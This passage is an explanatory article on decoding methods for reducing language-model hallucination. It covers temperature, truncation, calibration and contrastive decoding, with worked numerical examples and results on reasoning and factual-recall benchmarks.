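# Contrastive and calibrated decoding against hallucination: how reshaping a model's next-word probabilities works and what it costs

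## How does a language model pick its next word, and what counts as a hallucination?

Decoding is the step in which a language model picks each word from a set of probabilities to produce text. It happens every time the model answers a question, after training is over. Contrastive and calibrated decoding change those probabilities, and so change what the model writes. Researchers have proposed many such methods to reduce hallucination, the production of plausible statements that are false or that the material supplied to the model does not support.

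Language models still hallucinate in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, *All evaluations*, includes a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the test, 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79%.

### From scores to words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model receives as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. This split may help explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials when asked how many Ds the word contains. At each step, the model reads the text so far and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, called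 the next-token distribution.

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only three words is continuing the text "The capital of Australia is". In this invented example, it gives Sydney a logit of 2, Canberra (the correct answer) 1 and Melbourne 0. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and then divides each result by their sum, 11.11. The resulting probabilities are 0.665 for Sydney, 0.245 for Canberra and 0.090 for Melbourne.

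Temperature, written T, is a number that divides every logit before this calculation:

p(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T)

where z(w) is the logit of token w and the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. A temperature below one sharpens the distribution and a temperature above one flattens it.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
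| Canberra | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

Sydney ranks first in every column because dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change which is largest.

A decoding method then chooses a token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in the example it writes Sydney every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at a temperature of one it would write Canberra in roughly a quarter of attempts. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next token.

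Greedy decoding can miss a very probable word that follows a less probable one, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods. Suppose the most probable first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.3, while another first token has probability 0.4 and a continuation with 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first path, with a total probability of 0.18, and misses the second, with 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by extending several partial texts at once and keeping those with the highest total probability, but it isn't guaranteed to find the most probable text overall.

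The most probable text isn't always good, either. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the model GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 parallel texts repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, while sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent prose about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues blamed the incoherence on the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together turn up far too often. GPT-2 is long obsolete, but this diagnosis shaped the decoding methods that followed.

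Truncation removes the tail of least probable tokens before the next token is drawn. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the Australian example, top-k with k = 2 removes Melbourne and leaves Sydney at 0.731 and Canberra at 0.269. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 gives the same result, since 0.665 and 0.245 add up to 0.910. With p = 0.6, only Sydney remains.

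The case for the nucleus rule is that it keeps more or fewer tokens depending on the shape of the distribution, while k is fixed. After "She opened the", hundreds of nouns are reasonable, and a small k excludes most of them. Where only one or two tokens make sense, a large k lets in bad candidates, and the rescaling then makes them more likely than they were.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later gave a theoretical reason why cutting works. They proved that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that the remaining tokens all have a nonzero probability in the true language distribution, which the model approximates. But a token can be a possible continuation of an English sentence and still make the sentence false, as "Sydney" does.

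### Faithfulness and factuality

Whether a statement counts as a hallucination depends on what it is compared with, and researchers have used different references. *Faithfulness* is agreement with a supplied source, such as a passage, document or image. *Factuality* is agreement with the world, whatever the source contains. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopted this distinction and noted that some earlier work had checked facts against the source text, which makes faithfulness and factuality indistinguishable.

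*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which being faithful to a source differs from being factually correct. A passage names the previous holder of an office, and a user asks who holds it today. If the model copies the name, its answer is faithful to the passage but false. If it names the current holder using what it learned in training, its answer is true, but the passage does not support it. If the user instead asks who held the office *according to the passage*, the old name is the right answer, although neither the passage nor the world has changed.

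A decoding method that pushes a model towards its source text will score well on this example under one criterion and badly under the other. Anyone reading a reported reduction in "hallucination" therefore has to find out which criterion the test applied, which can be hard to tell from the word alone. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, count both failures as hallucination. Their factuality hallucinations include crediting Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. Their faithfulness hallucinations include answers that contradict themselves, and a summary that places the source of the Nile in some mountain ranges when the supplied text places it in the Great Lakes region.

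Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to this broad usage in *HalluLens*. They define a hallucination as output that conflicts with the input or the training data, and treat factual error as a separate problem. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and after the 2024 Paris games a user asks it for the latest Summer Olympics. If it answers Tokyo, the answer is out of date but is not a hallucination under their definition, because it matches the training data. Conversely, suppose a document places the 2024 games in Cape Town, and a user asks where they took place *according to the document*. If the model answers Paris, the answer is true but counts as a hallucination, because it conflicts with the input. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) treats a similar case the same way, in which the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model gives the correct year, 1998.

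The narrower definition has some merit, since a model can hardly report what happened after its training ended. But training data are hard to check against because they are enormous and often secret. Bang and colleagues had to build part of their test on Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes avoiding the dispute by stating which reference counts as true and how to resolve conflicts between references. A claim is then a hallucination if it is false under those choices. This seems the right approach for evaluating decoding methods, because what to call an error matters less than which source the test treated as authoritative.

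### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Calibration is separate from whether any one answer is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the size of each bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70 right, then another 100 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.2 and zero, so the calibration error is 0.1. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. For example, assigning a probability of 0.25 to every option of every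 four-option question gives perfect calibration but no information about which option is correct.

Models fresh from pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text from a large corpus, tend to be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that if multiplying the probabilities of all the high-probability outputs by a common factor would improve the model's predictions, training will usually make that easy improvement. They also prove theorems that link this kind of calibration to a minimum error rate. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports good calibration in nearly all the base models tested on short answers, including models with a billion parameters or fewer.

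The models people use are trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations, and this often damages calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For the smaller of two Qwen3 models, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 73.0%, but calibration error also rose, from 0.04 to 0.24. Across all six models, tuning and the chat format together added about 16 percentage points of calibration error. A method that reshapes such a model's probabilities therefore starts with numbers that are already unreliable measures of confidence.

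One simple repair, used by Guo and colleagues, is to fit a single temperature on held-out examples and divide all the logits by it. This reduced an image classifier's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Accuracy stayed the same because temperature never changes the top choice.

When *recalibration* names a decoding method, it can be used more loosely to mean adjusting scores to remove an estimated bias. For example, an engineer who finds that a model overrates famous cities might subtract 1.5 from Sydney's logit. The new probabilities are 0.307 for Sydney, 0.506 for Canberra and 0.186 for Melbourne. This improves the answer, but it doesn't guarantee that statements the model makes with a probability of 0.506 are correct about half the time, which would have to be measured.

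### Truncating and reshaping

That adjustment changed the order of the tokens, which neither temperature nor truncation can do. Truncation removes some tokens and leaves the rest in their old order, so it could put Canberra ahead of Sydney only by removing Sydney, and the common truncation rules always keep the most probable token. Reshaping changes the scores of individual tokens by different amounts. It appeals as a remedy for hallucination because the true answer is sometimes in second or third place, and reshaping can move it to first. But the same operation can also move a false token above a true one. If the model had ranked Canberra first to begin with, a misjudged subtraction could have put Sydney on top.

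Reshaping methods obtain their corrections in three main ways:

- **Subtracting.** Contrastive decoding computes a second prediction that is worse or less informed, and lowers the scores of tokens that this weaker prediction also favours, usually with a mask that bars very improbable tokens.
- **Adding.** Other methods raise the scores of tokens that some further source of evidence supports, such as a retrieved passage or a closer look at an image.
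- **Recalibrating.** A third group estimates a systematic bias in the model's scores and adjusts the scores to cancel it.

None of these decoding methods change the model's weights. Wang and colleagues consider this their main advantage, because retraining a model with tens of billions of parameters takes a great deal of computing, and a decoding rule can often be moved from one model to another with little change. But the user needs access to the model's token scores, which a service that returns only text does not provide. Methods that compute a second prediction also need extra computing for every token. Some methods need preparation too, and four of the 15 core studies of token scoring in Huang's review used example data to set thresholds or other choices before the method could run.

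Reshaping a model's probabilities cannot supply a fact that is in neither the model nor its input. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn. The correct date presumably had some probability, and a reshaping method might have raised it. But if the model never learned the birthday, nothing distinguishes that date from the other 364, and the method could raise it only by luck. If a search puts the birthday into the prompt, a decoding method can help the model use it.

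## How does contrastive decoding work, and why does plain subtraction go wrong?

The idea of subtracting a weaker prediction comes from chatbots. In the mid-2010s a neural chatbot would answer all kinds of messages with "I don't know", because that reply is fairly probable after almost any message. In 2016 a group of researchers proposed scoring each candidate reply by its log-probability given the message, minus a share of its log-probability with no message at all:

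log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

λ sets the strength of the subtraction. "I don't know" is common in any conversation, so its second term is high and it loses much of its score. A reply that is probable only after this particular message loses less.

Even when the model isn't given the message, a grammatical reply is more probable than a garbled one. The subtraction therefore penalised grammatical replies as well as dull ones, and some replies came out ungrammatical. To prevent this, the researchers applied the penalty only to the first few words of a reply. Later methods subtract other things and use other remedies, but they face the same difficulty, because a worse prediction is still right about a great deal and subtracting it penalises what it gets right.

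### Expert minus amateur

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, turned the subtraction into a general way of writing text. They paired a large model, the expert, with the smallest model of the same family, the amateur. One pair came from OPT, a family of open models from Meta, with 13 billion parameters against 125 million. Small models repeat themselves, wander off topic and contradict themselves more than large ones do. Li and colleagues reasoned that text which the expert rates much more highly than the amateur should be comparatively free of these faults. The score of a token w is the difference between the two log-probabilities, which equals the log of their ratio:

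log p+(w) − log p−(w) = log( p+(w) / p−(w) )

where p+ is the expert's probability and p− the amateur's. The goal is the continuation with the highest total score. Nobody can check every continuation, so they used beam search with five parallel texts.

In the paper's example, a text says that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, Hawaii, and continues "He was born in". The expert assigns high probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which would repeat the previous sentence, and only 0.1 to "1961", the year of his birth. The amateur's prediction is even more skewed towards repetition, so "1961" has a much higher ratio of expert to amateur probability and is chosen.

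Scores for whole passages of Wikipedia text partly support this reasoning. Under the expert alone, repetitive machine-written text averaged −0.79 per token and the human originals −3.20, so a search for the most probable text will find repetition. The contrast reversed the order, with 0.21 for the repetitive text and 0.62 for the originals. But text that Li and colleagues had sampled from the expert scored 0.59, almost as high as the originals, and one of these samples described a long, entirely invented career in Canada for an Australian air force officer. The contrast seems to be much better at distinguishing repetitive text from varied text than at distinguishing invention from fact.

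The main evidence for the method was a human evaluation. Li and colleagues took the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia entries and stories, and used each decoding method to generate 256 more tokens. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read two continuations at a time and picked the more coherent and the more fluent, or rated them similar. For coherence, they chose contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling and 6.4 times as often as typical decoding, another sampling method. For fluency, the ratios were 1.4 and 3.5. Workers preferred nucleus sampling for fluency in one of its six comparisons with contrastive decoding, on stories generated by GPT-2 XL, by 49% to 40%.

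These margins are large, at least for models from 2019 to 2022, but nobody asked the judges whether the text was true. The paper illustrates coherence with a sample about the 1991 video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The sample stays on its subject throughout, but its description of the game as a 1992 expansion pack for *Sonic CD*, which came out in 1993, is a hallucination. It is still more coherent than the nucleus version, which drifts into the format of an email and then into a singer's career.

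### "NetMessage" and "unicorn"

Plain subtraction fails in two ways, and Li and colleagues gave an example of each. After the Obama prompt, the expert's probability for the token "NetMessage" was 3×10⁻⁹ and the amateur's was 8×10⁻¹⁴. Both are almost zero, but the first is nearly 40,000 times the second, which makes a contrast of 10.6, the highest of any token and far above that of "1961". This is a *false positive*, an implausible token that scores high because the amateur's probability for it is even lower than the expert's. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which can be large even when both are tiny.

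The other example is the word "unicorn", which the models write as two tokens, "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its contrast is close to zero (6×10⁻⁴). Any other token scores higher if its probability is at least 0.1% greater under the expert than under the amateur, in relative terms. This is a *false negative*, meaning that a valid token is penalized because the amateur also gives it a high probability. *Beyond Logits* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same penalty on words such as "the" and "of" in models that describe images, but uses the opposite term, "false positive".

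An appendix to the 2022 paper helps explain why both failures happen. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two models writes the next token, and an onlooker has to guess which one did. The probability that the expert wrote it is p+/(p+ + p−), which increases with the contrast. For "orn" it is almost exactly one half, because both models would have written it. For "NetMessage" it is above 99.99%. Maximising the contrast therefore selects the text most likely to have come from the expert rather than the other model, even if that text is nonsense.

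### The plausibility mask

Li and colleagues' solution was to let the contrast choose only among tokens that the expert already considers reasonable. A token stays in the running if

p+(w) ≥ μ × (the highest p+ of any token)

and otherwise its score becomes minus infinity. They called this rule the adaptive plausibility constraint and set μ to 0.1 throughout, so a token needs at least a tenth of the leader's probability.

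The rule fixes both examples. It removes "NetMessage", whose probability is many orders of magnitude below the threshold. After "unic", the threshold is 0.099 and all tokens other than "orn" have a combined probability of about 0.01, so only "orn" remains and it is chosen whatever its contrast. More generally, with μ at 0.1, the most likely token is the only one left if its probability exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Below that, other tokens may also remain, depending on how the rest of the probability is spread.

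The method depends heavily on this mask. When Li and colleagues removed it from a GPT-2 XL run, the score on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. (The same output got a perfect score for diversity, since gibberish hardly ever repeats itself.)

The mask can also work without an amateur. Setting λ to zero and sampling from the surviving tokens gives min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Turning Up the Heat* as an alternative to nucleus sampling. They acknowledge the earlier constraint and recommend thresholds between 0.05 and 0.1. One practical difference is that common software applies min-p after temperature has changed the ratios between tokens. In one of their examples, a sentence about rainbows ends with "dispersion of", and the model gives "light" 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. A threshold of 0.1 would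 leave only "light". At a temperature of three, the probabilities become 34.4% and 8.1%, so "sunlight" survives.

How much min-p improves on nucleus sampling is disputed. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) found that the original paper had left out a third of the human ratings collected for it. Still, the mask clearly affects what a model writes when it samples, with or without a subtraction. Under greedy decoding, the mask alone changes nothing because the most probable token always survives. Experiments that use sampled answers therefore need a run with the mask and no amateur. Otherwise, researchers may attribute the mask's effect to the contrast. This risk matters for the image benchmarks.

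### The weighted form

Among the tokens that survive the mask, the original score takes no account of how probable each one is. A token with a probability of 0.07 competes with one of 0.60 on their ratios alone. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a version that keeps the expert's own opinion in the score:

(1 + λ) log p+(w) − λ log p−(w)

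Softmax turns these scores back into probabilities. Before its final rescaling, each token has

p+(w)^(1+λ) / p−(w)^λ = p+(w) × ( p+(w) / p−(w) )^λ

Each token's new probability is proportional to its old one times a correction factor. The factor is above one when the expert's probability for the token is higher than the amateur's, and below one when it is lower. At λ = 0, the factor is one for every token, so the method is the same as ordinary decoding.

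O'Brien and Lewis used logits instead of log-probabilities. Within one model, the two differ by the same amount for every token, and the rescaling cancels that difference. A mask of μ = 0.1 keeps every token whose logit is within about 2.3 of the highest, because ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

The original log-ratio turns out to be the extreme case of the weighted form. Write the weighted score as log p+ + λ log(p+/p−) and divide it by λ, which leaves the order of the tokens as it was:

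(1/λ) log p+(w) + log( p+(w) / p−(w) )

As λ grows, the first term approaches zero, leaving only the log-ratio. The 2022 method ranked tokens by the log-ratio alone, which is equivalent to letting λ go to infinity. O'Brien and Lewis mostly used λ = 0.5.

A token whose probability is 0.1 under both models has a contrast of zero, so its weighted score before rescaling stays at 0.1 whatever λ is. At λ = 1, "NetMessage" scores 3×10⁻⁹ × 37,500, or about 0.0001, which is lower by a factor of almost a thousand. It would need a λ above 1.6 to score higher than the other token. This probably helps explain why O'Brien and Lewis found that their results hardly depended on μ as long as λ was below one.

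There is also a more ambitious reading of the formula. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, treat it as a forecast of what a bigger model would predict. Suppose that, within a family of models, the logit of each token rises or falls in a straight line as the models grow, with size on a logarithmic scale. The expert and the amateur then fix two points on each token's line, and the weighted score is the point further along it that belongs to a hypothetical larger model. The size of that model follows the same formula as the score:

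log(hypothetical size) = (1 + λ) log(expert size) − λ log(amateur size)

One of their pairs was a model with 6.9 billion parameters and one with 70 million. At λ = 1, the hypothetical model would have about 680 billion. It would be infinitely large in the original log-ratio, where λ is infinite. If the lines were straight, this method would give a very large model's predictions with far less compute than running one. Chang and colleagues think the lines often aren't straight, and that the forecast then overshoots. A token's logit may climb steeply between a tiny model and a medium-sized one and then level off.

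### A worked example

The Australian question from the previous section shows how the pieces interact. This time, the expert already ranks Canberra first, and the fourth word in the vocabulary, "kettle", makes no sense as an answer. The probabilities are invented, and I set λ to 1 and μ to 0.1.

| Token | Expert p+ | Amateur p− | Ratio p+/p− | Score p+ × ratio | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
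|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Melbourne | 0.1499 | 0.19999999 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| kettle | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0 |

Without the mask, "kettle" gets the highest score. The expert gave it a probability of only one in ten thousand, but the amateur gave it one in a hundred million, and the ratio between them is large enough to outweigh the expert's low probability. The weighted form alone can therefore still select nonsense, even at a moderate strength.

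The mask sets a threshold of 0.06, a tenth of Canberra's probability, which removes "kettle" but leaves Sydney ahead of Canberra. Both models had ranked Canberra first, but the amateur did so more confidently than the expert, so subtracting its score pushed Canberra below Sydney. Greedy decoding with either model alone would have given the correct answer.

If the question had been about Australia's largest city, the contrast would have lifted the right answer from second place to first with the same numbers. The two cases can't be distinguished from the probabilities alone. The method relies on the assumption that where the expert and the amateur differ, the difference favours the correct answer.

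A smaller λ weakens the subtraction. With these numbers and no mask, Canberra scores highest until λ reaches about 0.82, then Sydney does until about 0.94, and "kettle" does above that. At λ = 0.5, greedy decoding gives the right answer, but sampling from the unmasked scores would produce "kettle" about nine times in a thousand instead of once in ten thousand.

### What the mask leaves unrepaired

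It is possible to work out exactly when a surviving token overtakes the leader. Let the leader have probability p under the expert and the rival r × p, where r is at least μ. The rival wins if

(r × p)^(1+λ) / p−(rival)^λ > p^(1+λ) / p−(leader)^λ

The p on each side cancels, and rearranging gives

p−(leader) / p−(rival) > (1/r)^((1+λ)/λ)

The left side is the amateur's probability for the leader divided by its probability for the rival. At λ = 1 the exponent is 2. If the expert gives the rival a tenth of the leader's probability, the least that μ = 0.1 allows, the rival outscores the leader once the amateur's ratio exceeds 100. The table gives the required ratio for other cases.

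| Rival's probability, relative to the leader's | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Original log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 64 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

In the worked example, Sydney had 0.42 of Canberra's probability and needed a preference of 5.8 to 1. The amateur's was 7 to 1.

Current models probably don't often disagree enough for a token far behind the leader to overtake it. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied the weighted form without a mask to pairs of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, on school maths problems and MMLU questions. At 81.1% of positions, the expert's and amateur's probabilities for the token with the highest contrastive score were within a factor of about 2.7 of each other. But the factor was larger at the remaining positions, and a 200-token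 answer would contain almost 40 of those. The table also shows that a small disagreement is enough for a close rival to overtake the leading token.

Raising μ would better protect the model's most likely token, since fewer other tokens would pass the cut-off, but it would also leave the contrast fewer tokens to re-rank. At μ = 1 only the most likely token remains (barring an exact tie), and the method becomes greedy decoding. Chang and colleagues make a similar complaint about masks and other cut-offs. They say that removing rare tokens "alleviates, but does not completely solve the problem", while removing too many makes the output monotonous.

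The mask can also preserve the expert's confident mistakes. Li and colleagues defended the rule by arguing that an expert is very confident only about easy decisions, such as the end of "unicorn", and spreads its probability more widely where the amateur has a bad tendency that needs correcting. That may have been reasonable for GPT-2 and OPT, which had no chat training, but instruction tuning tends to make models overconfident, as the calibration tests in the previous section found. If a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.95, the mask removes Canberra before the contrast can raise its score.

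### When two models' errors cancel

All of this leaves open why the bet should pay off at all. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, answer with a simple model of the errors. Suppose each token has an ideal logit, and that the expert's logit misses it by δ+ and the amateur's by δ−. The weighted score is then

ideal logit + (1 + λ) δ+ − λ δ−

In the best case, the amateur's error is k times the expert's error, δ+. The remaining error is then (1 − λ(k − 1)) δ+. With λ = 1 and k = 1.5, that is half the expert's error.

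In the worst case that Tao and colleagues consider, the two models' errors have nothing to do with each other. Nothing cancels, and the subtraction adds the amateur's mistakes to an enlarged copy of the expert's. If the expert's errors have a variance of ε², the variance of the result is

(1 + λ)² ε² + λ² k² ε²

With the same λ and k this comes to 6.25 ε², so the typical error is 2.5 times what it was before. Most real pairs will fall between the two cases. If the formula is extended to partly correlated errors, the break-even correlation for these values of λ and k is 0.875, below which the expert would do better alone. Real errors are surely messier, but the calculation suggests that the amateur's errors have to resemble the expert's quite closely.

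Subtraction can also overshoot. With k = 3 and λ = 1, the best case leaves an error as large as the original, in the opposite direction.

An ideal amateur exaggerates the expert's mistakes and otherwise matches the expert. Li and colleagues' experiments with various amateurs fit this fairly well. When they used one model as both expert and amateur, there was no difference to exploit, and the text was highly repetitive. A bigger size gap between the two models gave better text, but only up to a point. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, makes so many mistakes the expert doesn't make that using it as the amateur lowered the MAUVE score to 0.73.

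Tao and colleagues instead chose an amateur very close to the expert. They fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples, pushed its weights a little further in the direction that training had moved them, and contrasted the result with the fine-tuned model. The gain was small. DeepSeek-7B-Chat's average accuracy on law, maths and logic questions rose from 49.8% after fine-tuning to 50.5% with the extra push, and to 50.8% when they added the contrast.

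Subtraction also picks up differences between the models that have nothing to do with quality. Chang and colleagues imagine an amateur whose training text mentioned Biden more often, relative to Trump, than the expert's did. The contrast would then push the output towards Trump, even in a sentence about who was president after the 2020 election. Huang worries that a reference model that researchers weaken on purpose to display a fault may also lose ordinary command of the language. The subtraction would then reward general fluency and reveal little about the fault.

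Li and colleagues had already found that subtracting a smaller model did not help with summarisation. They used a small model trained for that task as the amateur, and contrastive decoding produced summaries that overlapped less with the reference summaries than those from plain beam search. Their explanation was that both models' most probable summaries were already good, so there was no flaw for the contrast to remove.

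## Does subtracting a weaker model lower the score of obvious correct answers?

Small models already get many easy facts right, so subtracting one could penalise correct answers that a larger model scores highly. O'Brien and Lewis found signs of this in 2023, when contrastive decoding made Meta's first LLaMA models better at maths word problems but slightly worse at recalling facts. Those models had no instruction tuning and are now outdated, but the experiments are still useful because they varied the contrast strength, the size of the expert and the training of the amateur, which few later studies have done.

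### Better reasoning, worse recall

The main test was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The experts had 7 to 65 billion parameters, and the amateur, trained on the same data, had 1.5 billion. Each prompt included eight worked examples so that the models would write out their reasoning before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under greedy decoding.

| Contrast strength | 7B expert | 13B expert | 30B expert | 65B expert |
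|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (no contrast) | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| λ = 0.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| λ = 0.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| λ = 1 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

The largest expert gained 6.7 points at λ = 0.25, but at λ = 1 it did worse than with no contrast. The three smaller experts did best at λ = 0.5 and still beat their no-contrast scores at λ = 1. Strong subtraction seems to hurt performance more when the two models differ more.

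O'Brien and Lewis sorted the expert's mistakes on 100 of the problems by hand. With the contrast, misunderstandings fell from 24 to 21 and skipped steps from 22 to 20, but arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. The counts are small enough that these differences could be due to chance. A separate test on standalone multiplication and subtraction problems also showed no benefit, with the 65B model's accuracy going from 58.4% to 57.6%.

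Factual recall got slightly worse with contrastive decoding. The score fell from 60.0 to 57.8 on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test, and from 72.2 to 69.9 on TriviaQA. O'Brien and Lewis checked 100 answers from each method that TriviaQA's answer key had rejected, and found that about half were correct. After adjusting for this, they estimate scores of 85.8 without contrastive decoding and 83.7 with it, still a gap of about two points.

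CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, showed losses at every model size:

| Expert | Greedy decoding | With contrast (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 40.0 | 37.3 |
| 13B | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| 30B | 66.4 | 62.8 |
| 65B | 77.5 | 77.1 |

The results on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a science test with an easy part and a hard part, are perhaps the most suggestive. At λ = 1, the easy score fell from 79.1 to 76.9, while the hard score rose from 56.1 to 59.7. At λ = 0.5, the hard score rose almost as much and the easy score fell by only 0.1.

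These results fit the idea that subtraction penalises what the amateur model already gets right. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can often complete a well-known fact but can rarely plan a solution with several steps, so subtracting its predictions would favour multi-step reasoning at the expense of factual recall. But O'Brien and Lewis didn't check whether the amateur could answer the questions that the larger model got wrong only after subtraction, so this remains an interpretation.

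Their experiments with other amateurs also support this. With a fully trained 7B model as the amateur for the 65B expert, the GSM8K score fell to 49.9, below the 51.0 of greedy decoding. With the same 7B model taken from a tenth of the way through its training, the score was 57.0. The two amateurs were the same size, so the difference must come from what the model learned later in training.

The mask by itself could have produced some of these gains, at least when the model samples its answers. O'Brien and Lewis tested this on GSM8K by setting λ to zero and keeping μ at 0.1. The mask alone helped when they drew a single solution to each problem, but not when they sampled several and took the most common answer. With the full contrast, the 65B model's majority-vote score over 20 solutions rose from 68.0 to 74.0, so the subtraction did contribute something to reasoning. It gave no consistent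 improvement when the prompt left out the worked reasoning, which is how people usually ask factual questions.

### A forecast that overshoots

Chang and colleagues offered an explanation for both the gains and the losses. It starts from the theorem behind the forecast described in the previous section. Writing z+ and z− for a token's logits under the expert and the amateur, the weighted score is

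(1 + λ) z+ − λ z− = z+ + λ (z+ − z−)

The bracket on the right is the change in the logit from the small model to the large one. Contrastive decoding adds λ times that change to the expert's logit. The result matches a larger model's logit only if the straight-line assumption holds.

Chang and colleagues write the score as z+ − z−/T, where T is a temperature applied to the amateur. Multiplying this by 1 + λ gives the weighted form when

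T = (1 + λ)/λ

so λ = 1 corresponds to T = 2, and λ = 0.5 to T = 3. The theorem requires T to be above one, which holds for every positive λ. T = 1 gives the original log-ratio.

For the Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, the previous section's formula gave a hypothetical model size of about 680 billion parameters at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, it gives only about 69 billion.

The GSM8K scores allow a rough check on such forecasts. With the 30B expert and λ = 0.25, the formula gives a hypothetical model of about 63 billion parameters. Contrastive decoding scored 40.0, up from the 30B model's 35.2, but the real 65B model scored 51.0. With the 7B expert and λ = 1, the hypothetical model has about 33 billion parameters. Contrastive decoding scored 11.0, while the real 30B model scored 35.2. If the logits followed straight lines, the scores should have been much closer. The forecast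 may point in a useful direction, but it is a poor substitute for the larger model.

### Bees and invertebrates

According to Chang and colleagues, straight-line extrapolation does the most harm when a question has an obvious answer. In their example, the clues in a question about flying animals point to bees. The expert and the amateur both assign "Bees" a high probability, but only the expert also gives some probability to "Invertebrates", a rarer word. Contrastive decoding ranks "Invertebrates" first because its probability rises a lot from the amateur to the expert, while that of "Bees" barely changes. "Invertebrates" is a worse answer, since many invertebrates can't fly. Chang and colleagues call this tendency "obvious blindness".

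Some invented probabilities show how it happens at λ = 1:

| Token | Amateur | Expert | Growth | Expert × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Invertebrates | 0.005 | 0.15 | 30 | 4.5 |

The method scores each token as if its probability would grow by the same factor again. For "Invertebrates" this gives 4.5, which is impossible for a probability. Softmax then rescales the scores to add up to one. If "Invertebrates" and "Bees" are the only candidates, they end up with 0.88 and 0.12. A mask of μ = 0.1 doesn't help, because the expert's probability for "Invertebrates" is well above the cutoff. "Bees" also became more likely as the model grew, and it lost only because a token that starts at 0.40 can't grow thirtyfold.

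This is the same false negative as in the "unicorn" example, but here the mask can't repair it. Chang and colleagues also give a milder example, the phrase "President of the United States Joe Biden". Under the original log-ratio, the probability of the correct next token is close to zero at every position, because the amateur model can also complete the phrase. At λ = 1 the probability is higher, but still far below what the Pythia models themselves assign.

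### Fitting a curve through several models

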